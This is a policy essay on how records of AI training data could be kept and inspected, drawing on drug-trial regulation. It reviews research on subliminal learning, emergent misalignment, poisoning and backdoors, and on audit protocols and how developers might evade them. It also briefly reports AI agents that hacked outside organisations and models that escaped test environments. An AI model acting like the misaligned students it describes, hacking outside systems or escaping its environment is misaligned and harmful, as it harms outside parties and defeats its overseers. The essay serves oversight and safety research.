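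The newest evidence comes from surveys, not from labelling. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones, and logged what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using a chatbot if they copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. In the basic survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform that many academics use, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some worked together.

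These rates probably do not carry over to professional labellers, whom a vendor may vet and train. The researchers also could not confirm who had used a chatbot. But the gap between the two platforms is far too large to be due to chance, and both had screened for workers with approval ratings above 98%. The record of every label should therefore include where the vendor recruits its labellers.

Some of the patterns in suspected chatbot users' answers were crude. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of them answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other participants wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects chose a scientist, compared with only one of the other participants. Response time didn't help identify the suspects, who if anything took longer. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5%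 of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

These checks work on written answers, such as the sample answers that some labellers compose. A preference label is a single click, so there is no pasted text or writing style to detect. The researchers could not tell whether the people they suspected had used a chatbot for the multiple-choice questions.

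A vendor could compare each labeller's answers with those of popular models. Suppose honest labellers agree with a certain model on 70% of questions. Over 100 questions, a labeller who copies the model half the time will agree with it on about 85. Fewer than one honest labeller in 1,000 would agree that often by chance. This check catches only people who copy a model the vendor tests. It also becomes less reliable as models learn to choose as people do, because honest labellers then agree with them more often.

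Undetected chatbot use lowers the quality of the data and also makes the log inaccurate. An entry can be complete and legible, with a time and a guideline version, but list labeller 4471 as the author of a sample answer that an unrecorded model wrote. Research on synthetic data suggests that the author field could be the most damaging one to get wrong.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

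Developers also openly generate a lot of fine-tuning data by having one model, the teacher, write examples for another, the student. Attributing this data looks easy, because the EMA accepts a system as the originator of data. A developer might also expect to be able to check it by reading a sample.

Cloud, Le and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this copy named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Cloud, Le and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model picked up broadly harmful behaviour, even after they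 had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

One hypothesis is that a model's outputs are entangled, so that anything that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. A student that learns to favour those numbers then comes to favour owls too. This would work best if the student had the same entanglements as the teacher, and the effect is most consistent when they share a base model. In the original experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from a GPT-4.1 model to a Qwen model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

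Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. A teacher model instructed to love dolphins paraphrased statements about subjects such as microscopes, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was still 18 points. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two or three for wolves and elephants, and statistically insignificant for owls. A trial monitor who compared each paraphrase with its source would have passed almost all of them, because the meanings matched.

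Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues extended the finding to more worrying traits in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They adjusted a teacher model's internal activity so that it cheated at a chess game it could not otherwise win, then trained students on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such questions, and never when the question contained a man's name. The students always showed the trait less strongly than the teacher, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the set-up.

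A model can apparently pass on a trait just by choosing between another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student model wrote number sequences and a cat-loving judge model chose between them. Training on those choices strengthened the student's liking for cats, though results varied between animals. The judge also chose by comparing probabilities inside the model, which a developer's judge normally would not do. If a model had made the choice about ibuprofen, the record would need to identify that model as exactly as the one that wrote the answers.

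Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the danger is smaller than it looks. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Beyond Owls used LoRA throughout, so it does not answer this objection. Developers who train all the weights may face less risk, but their records should still show the training method and system prompt they used.

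Researchers are working on ways to detect the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through all eight new tasks it tried, despite two layers of filtering, and offers a method for identifying and blocking them. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) steered teacher models by adding a known vector to the models' internal activity, and found that the training signal from the resulting data correlated with that vector. An auditor could make the same comparison only if she knew which teacher to examine.

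### Narrow data with broad effects

Unlike subliminal data, which look harmless to any reader, the data that cause emergent misalignment often look wrong, but a reader would badly underestimate the consequences. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example telling users to electrocute themselves. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

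When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. A developer that stored the code without the requests would have two nearly identical datasets with very different effects. The request is metadata in the trial sense, like the unit on a blood-pressure reading. The contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on an open model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version.

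Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They measured the rate of each of eight kinds of bad behaviour before training (*r*) and after (*r*′), then calculated a score, (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time after training. If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 75% after, its score is 0.5. The models' average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

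The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scored lowest, which might mean that developers are solving the problem. However, the researchers suspect that Qwen scored low because its unusual design keeps LoRA from modifying much of the model. Gemma averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests after training.

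Screening a dataset on one model therefore proves little about its effect on another. A drug manufacturer can test a batch of lactose once and use it in several products, but a developer would have to test the same fine-tuning set on each model it trains. The choice of test also matters. On average, the eight models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use, but they became more discriminatory. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) also add evidence that fine-tuning data can pass screening and still do harm.

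### What a record of synthetic data can do

In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with a few sentences of different hidden instructions, so a log listing only the model's name would have been identical for both. A useful record includes the teacher's exact version, its base model, its system prompt and any steering, the requests it answered, and the version of each filter. The developer needs to record this only once for each batch of texts, as a drug factory does for a batch of tablets, and attach a manifest of the texts.

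With such records, a developer that discovers a fault in a teacher model can find every student that learned from it. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so later models could inherit flaws that nobody noticed in time. The developer can also see which students share a base model with their teacher and test those hardest, or choose a teacher from another family.

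The record also lets the developer send the same requests to a clean teacher, train a second student on its replies, and compare the two students. The researchers used this kind of control to show that the trait came from the teacher. The control requires the original requests and settings, and its cost rises from low to high with the size of the fine-tuning run.

None of this reveals a trait that nobody has thought to look for. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits as well as tracking provenance, which requires asking it the right questions. Even a thorough test could miss a secret preference that appears only in rare situations.

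The record also ends wherever a supplier stops answering questions. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model from the open Qwen family on sample answers bought from a vendor whose generator also descends from Qwen. Traits pass most reliably between models that share a base, and the company will not know that these two do unless its contract requires the vendor to name the generator's base model.

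## Whether training data records could be inspected

A developer can use a contract to get records from its suppliers, but only an official with legal powers can get them from the developer. Drug inspectors have such powers, and their visits are worth making because six conditions usually hold:

- Someone has kept a record of the work.
- The inspector can check the record against something the company does not control.
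- An event, such as an application to sell a drug, prompts her to look.
- The company stands to lose more from a bad finding than it gained by cheating.
- She understands the records and can read secrets without spreading them.
- The faults she can find bear on whether people are safe.

An inspection achieves little if even one of these is missing.

Records of AI training data exist for some models. Anyone can download the document list for Ai2's Dolma 3 Pool, while a closed company's records may be good, incomplete or missing. The copyright suits against OpenAI revealed that the company had deleted two datasets of books in 2022 and that the researchers who assembled them had left. A law could require manifests from now on at little expense, but nobody can write one for a deleted corpus.

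### Checking the list against its sources

An inspector who obtains a training data manifest still has to confirm that its entries match real documents, and that the model trained on those documents and nothing else.

Matching entries to documents is easy for crawled pages. An inspector can pick 300 entries at random, fetch each capture from Common Crawl, run the developer's extraction program on it and compare the hashes. If all 300 match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong. Common Crawl can serve as the source record, like a nurse's paper worksheet in a clinical trial, because the developer cannot alter it.

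Publishers hold copies of the text they licensed, which an inspector could compare with the developer's records. Labels are harder to check, since often only the vendor has a second record, and the vendor wants to look good. Synthetic data may have no second copy, but the inspector could send the logged requests to the same teacher model and see whether the replies are similar.

### Showing that the model trained on the list

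A manifest can be accurate and still describe the wrong corpus. A company might train on a million pirated books and hand over a list without them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a way to catch this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes into one string, adds a random number, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*), where H is the hash function, ∘ means joining, the *d*s are the documents and *r* is the random number.
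2. Public programs turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will read the documents.
3. The developer trains in that order and regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
4. Afterwards the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that it produces the declared starting weights and reading order.
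6. The auditor takes a small sample of the documents from each stretch of training and measures how well the checkpoints before and after it predict them.
7. The auditor repeats any stretch that looks odd, starting from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next.

The seed ties the model to one list of documents, because changing a single letter in one document produces a different seed and so a completely different reading order. If a developer later removed pirated books from its list, the new order would not match its checkpoints. If the developer also deposited the seed with a regulator before training, the deposit would show that the list existed by that date.

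The sixth step relies on models briefly overfitting to the data they were just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's error on a document from its average error on documents held out of training. Suppose the held-out average stays at 2.90 while the error on the hospital's page falls from 2.88 at one checkpoint to 2.70 at the next. The page's score rises from 0.02 to 0.20, which suggests that the model was trained on it in between. One page is weak evidence, but the average score over thousands of pages shows a clear pattern.

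The researchers tried to defeat their own tests using a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. When they spliced two training runs together to hide the second run's data, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorized the text it had supposedly been trained on earlier. Blending the weights to smooth out the jump also failed, because the blended checkpoints did not come from real training. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to distinguish an accurately reported run from one that had skipped 5% of the data in a stretch of training. The tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training did, not counting any repeated stretches of training.

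Secretly adding data is harder to catch, because the auditor cannot test for documents she doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% extra data from a different source to one stretch of training, the weights moved suspiciously far, and rerunning that stretch confirmed the addition. But that 5% came to about 25 million tokens, more than 60 times the length of 250 average web documents. They acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions, and so cannot find copyright violations or planted backdoors.

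The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model produces them. It requires the auditor to have similar hardware and to see the developer's data, code and weights. The auditor would not need to see the whole list if the developer arranged the hashes as a tree, hashing them in pairs and then hashing the results in pairs until one value remained. The developer could then prove that one page belonged to a list of 15 billion by revealing 34 hashes, about a kilobyte. If the developer sorted the list first, it could prove that a text was absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the text's hash would have fallen between. These proofs cover only exact copies, since moving one comma changes the hash.

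### Newer methods

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer produce the evidence during training. For every update to the weights, their software records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update, then signs the record and links it to the previous one. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they follow from the declared data. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times the memory. Someone who holds the resulting certificate can check whether particular text was in the training data.

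The method can catch additions that Choi and colleagues' tests miss. If a developer spread 250 undeclared documents across 250 updates, the chance that the software would repeat at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%. The chance would fall to 1% if the developer put all 250 documents in one update, which would be possible in a run like Olmo 3's, with about 5,000 documents per update.

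Liu and Sharma's design also relies heavily on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer cannot forge it. A trial inspector would object to this, because the EMA does not let a sponsor have exclusive control of trial data. Another design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would tap the network cable between the data centre and the outside world to keep an independent record of what went in. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a company could disguise its data as something harmless, or have a model generate the data inside the data centre.

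A similar problem arises when a company pays a cloud firm to fine-tune a model. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the firm commit to its checkpoints before it learns which stretches of the fine-tuning a committee will repeat. Different chips give slightly different results even when everyone is honest, so the committee first measures how large those differences normally are and rejects anything beyond them. In the paper's tests, this added 14.3% to the computing and caught every attack tried. The method does not keep the data private if there is a dispute.

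Ideally, a developer would prove its claim without showing anyone the data. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, and *ZKPROV* (2025) uses one to show that a model was fine-tuned on datasets an authority has approved. The obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs nearly a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, and the largest model in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues had 1,300 times as many. Liu and Sharma also cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, whose title states that such verification is possible for frontier training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to repeat parts of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust, though someone would have to build one that is secure enough.

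For a training run costing $100 million, the basic tests from Choi and colleagues would add about $1.3 million. The slowdown Liu and Sharma measured would add as much as $19 million if it stayed the same at that scale, which nobody has shown. Drug sponsors spend 9% to 14% of a trial's budget on monitoring, so the lower figure is modest and the higher one is not unreasonable. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such schemes, still calls these protocols nascent.

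All of these methods are designed to catch a developer that lies about its data. A developer that honestly lists 250 planted pages without knowing they were planted will pass every test.

### Asking the model instead

Outsiders without access to the records often try to infer the training data from the model itself. In a membership test, for example, they measure how well the model predicts a given text and conclude that it trained on the text if the prediction is unusually good. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this cannot be convincing evidence. Judging whether a prediction is unusually good requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not trained on the text, and nobody outside the company can train that version. Comparing the text with articles written after training ended doesn't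 solve this, because newer articles differ in other ways, such as the events they describe.

They accept three other kinds of proof. One is a canary, a random string that the owner adds before publishing. Suppose the hospital puts a random nine-digit number on its blood-pressure page, and a model later assigns that number a higher probability than all but 999 of the billion possibilities. The chance of this happening by luck is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Owners can also watermark their text with a statistical pattern, or get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. None of these methods can prove that a text was absent from the training data, because a model may not have memorized a number it saw once, and Apertus's developers trained their models specifically not to reproduce passages word for word.

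A court may also decline to answer questions about training when a claimant cannot prove that its work was used. A Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in the publisher Like Company's suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had trained Gemini, and treated the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible. A publisher can hardly show what is in a corpus that only Google can search. The opinion, which does not bind the court, also reasoned that training is not an online use of a press publication.

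### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Office has been able to ask about training data on a publisher's behalf since 2 August 2026, when its powers over general-purpose models took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps of increasing severity.

| Power | What the office may do | How it might use this on training data |
|---|---|---|
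| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Ask for the log of a filter the company says it ran |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Get access to a model, including source code, and appoint independent experts | Test for a planted phrase |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Order retraining without a poisoned dataset |
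| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish a false summary |

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. Fines alone may not deter a large company. If it put the chance of discovery at one in ten, even the maximum fine would outweigh only gains worth less than 0.3% of its turnover. Having to withdraw a model would cost far more, and is the closest equivalent to the FDA refusing a laboratory's data.

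The table lists no power to enter premises. EU lawmakers added inspection powers this summer, but *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) says they cover certain AI systems, such as products whose maker also built the underlying model. ChatGPT would fit that description. However, the duty to document training data falls on the model's provider, and it is unclear whether an inspector examining the chatbot could also inspect the model's training records.

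AI companies do not have to apply for permission, so the AI Office has no equivalent of a drug application to prompt an inspection. It depends on tips and incidents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The Ranbaxy and Cetero cases suggest the whistleblower tool could be the most valuable of these.

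The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv reported that it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had published no training-data summary. A company that ignores a request gets another one and then risks a fine. In October the office was also pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. None of these reports mentions a fine or a demand for a training corpus.

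The European Commission calls informal dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", and it may have little alternative while its staff is small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, whose speciality includes verifying AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But it is short of people who can do this work every day. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* argues that the law's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

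### What happened when outsiders got in

Courts and one American agency have already gone further than the AI Office. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. During discovery, when each side must show the other its evidence, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data. They spent more than 150 hours looking for their clients' articles, using virtual machines that OpenAI provided.

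In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased work that the newspapers' experts had saved on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names and folder structure, so the newspapers' lawyers could no longer tell which articles had come from which datasets, and the experts had to redo about a week's work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested. The recovered files are an example of what EMA means by data without metadata. To avoid the same loss, an inspector would need a workspace that the company cannot edit.

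The episode also shows that a company can let outsiders search a secret corpus under a confidentiality order. But the newspaper needed a lawsuit, expert witnesses and many months to search it, and few authors could afford that alone.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued on behalf of a much larger group. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models. The quality of the records affected who could claim, because Alsup let authors sue as a group over two pirate libraries that came with usable catalogues, but not over a third collection, Books3, whose works were much harder to identify.

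Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's order, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

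Everalbum was small enough to know which models it had to delete. A large developer trains new models on the outputs of old ones, so it would need the equivalent of a drug factory's batch records to carry out such an order in full. A court would probably also hesitate to impose such a severe remedy, since deleting a model because of one bad dataset might destroy something that cost $100 million and that millions of people use.

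### Whether the findings would bear on risk

The FDA rejects fabricated blood-pressure readings because they could make a useless drug look effective. Faults in training records are less directly linked to harm.

The link between training data and a model's behavior is clearest when an inspector already knows what to look for, such as pages planted in an attack or a grader that reads a model's reasoning when it shouldn't. She could also search a corpus for the questions in a safety test, since a company that trained on them has weaker evidence that its model is safe.

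The quality of training data records is only weakly linked to whether a model has dangerous knowledge. A model may learn the chemistry behind a weapon from thousands of lawful pages, each with a perfect record. Models can also pick up traits from number sequences generated by another model, and a reader could not recognise those traits in the data. A missing timestamp in a log of ten billion web pages will almost never mean that a model is dangerous, and inspectors who collected such faults would repeat trial monitoring's mistake of focusing on minor record errors.

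Inspectors could avoid reviewing most of a training corpus by checking specific claims that developers make about it. If a developer says it filtered out instructions for making pathogens, an inspector can test that claim by asking for the filter, its log and a random sample of the data it let through.

### The case for a drug regulator for AI

Several groups want to go beyond inspection and require approval before a model is released. Stein and Dunlop made this case for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). They argue that a company always knows more about its model than officials do. If the company needs approval, it has to produce the evidence, and any doubt counts against it. Otherwise, officials have to find the faults themselves. FDA can manage with few inspectors because the burden of proof is on applicants.

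*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how the FDA got this power. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Supporters of the analogy point out that a basic toxicity test would have prevented the deaths and that nobody was required to do one.

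*Certified Safe* proposes a process closer to aircraft approval than to drug approval. A company planning a very large training run would need authorisation before it started, based on the model's details, expected capabilities and security measures. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only after passing. The plan is mainly about capabilities and security, but its first stage would be a natural time to deposit the seed for a manifest. It would also give regulators an occasion to inspect records, which currently has to come from a leak or an accident.

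The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, finds in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than base models. A drug has a stated use that a trial can test, whereas a general model may write poems or advise on medicine. But a company that sells a chatbot for blood-pressure patients cannot tell a regulator what its supplier's model trained on. Drug law requires tablet makers to keep records of every ingredient lot. A health regulator could similarly require chatbot sellers to keep records of the training data behind their products, and base-model developers would then have to keep good records to keep their customers. This is consistent with AI Now's point about approval, since it would require only records.

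Carpenter and Ezell raise deeper doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics. They find that FDA-style regulation fits AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, risks may spread beyond the user, and many parties develop and adapt a model. An inspector of records can work around the first and last of these problems. A training run has a beginning and an end even if the product keeps changing, and the involvement of many parties is a reason to record who did what. But uncertainty about harms still leaves inspectors unsure which records matter.

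Companies object that inspections would expose trade secrets, especially the data mixture. FDA routinely reads secret formulas under a law that limits what it may disclose, and the New York Times case offers a model for supervised access. With hashes, an inspector could confirm most entries without seeing the mixture in plain form. But a patent usually protects a drug formula, while a data mixture is valuable only as long as rivals do not know it. An inspector who later joined a competitor could remember the main points. Barring inspectors from such jobs for a year or two would help, but would make them harder to recruit.

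Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is also a danger. Large developers can afford to shape the rules, and may welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Checking records leaves less room for favouritism than deciding whether a model is "safe", because whether a log exists is a matter of fact. A regulator can also publish its findings, as FDA does with warning letters. Even so, FDA's reviewers downgraded nearly 60% of inspectors' recommendations for the most serious rating, and GAO could not establish whether that was leniency or good judgement.

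The burden on small and open developers looks lighter than one might expect, because they already keep some of the best records. Apertus and Olmo 3 would need little extra work to satisfy an inspector, who could check a public dataset once for everyone who uses it. Answering legal requests would be a heavier burden, since a university team may not have a lawyer, and publishing a list of sources makes a developer easier to sue. A size threshold would spare small developers, but it would miss a small model made for a dangerous purpose, and planted documents can poison small models too.

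The hardest objection is that providers abroad might file nothing. The EU has much the same leverage over companies that want European customers as FDA has over laboratories in Mumbai. It can order a provider to withdraw its model from the market, which would give European firms reason to choose another supplier. Such an order works much less well for models whose weights anyone can download. FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists after the poisoned antibiotic of 1937 and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, but nobody could retrieve every copy of a file that thousands of people have copied.
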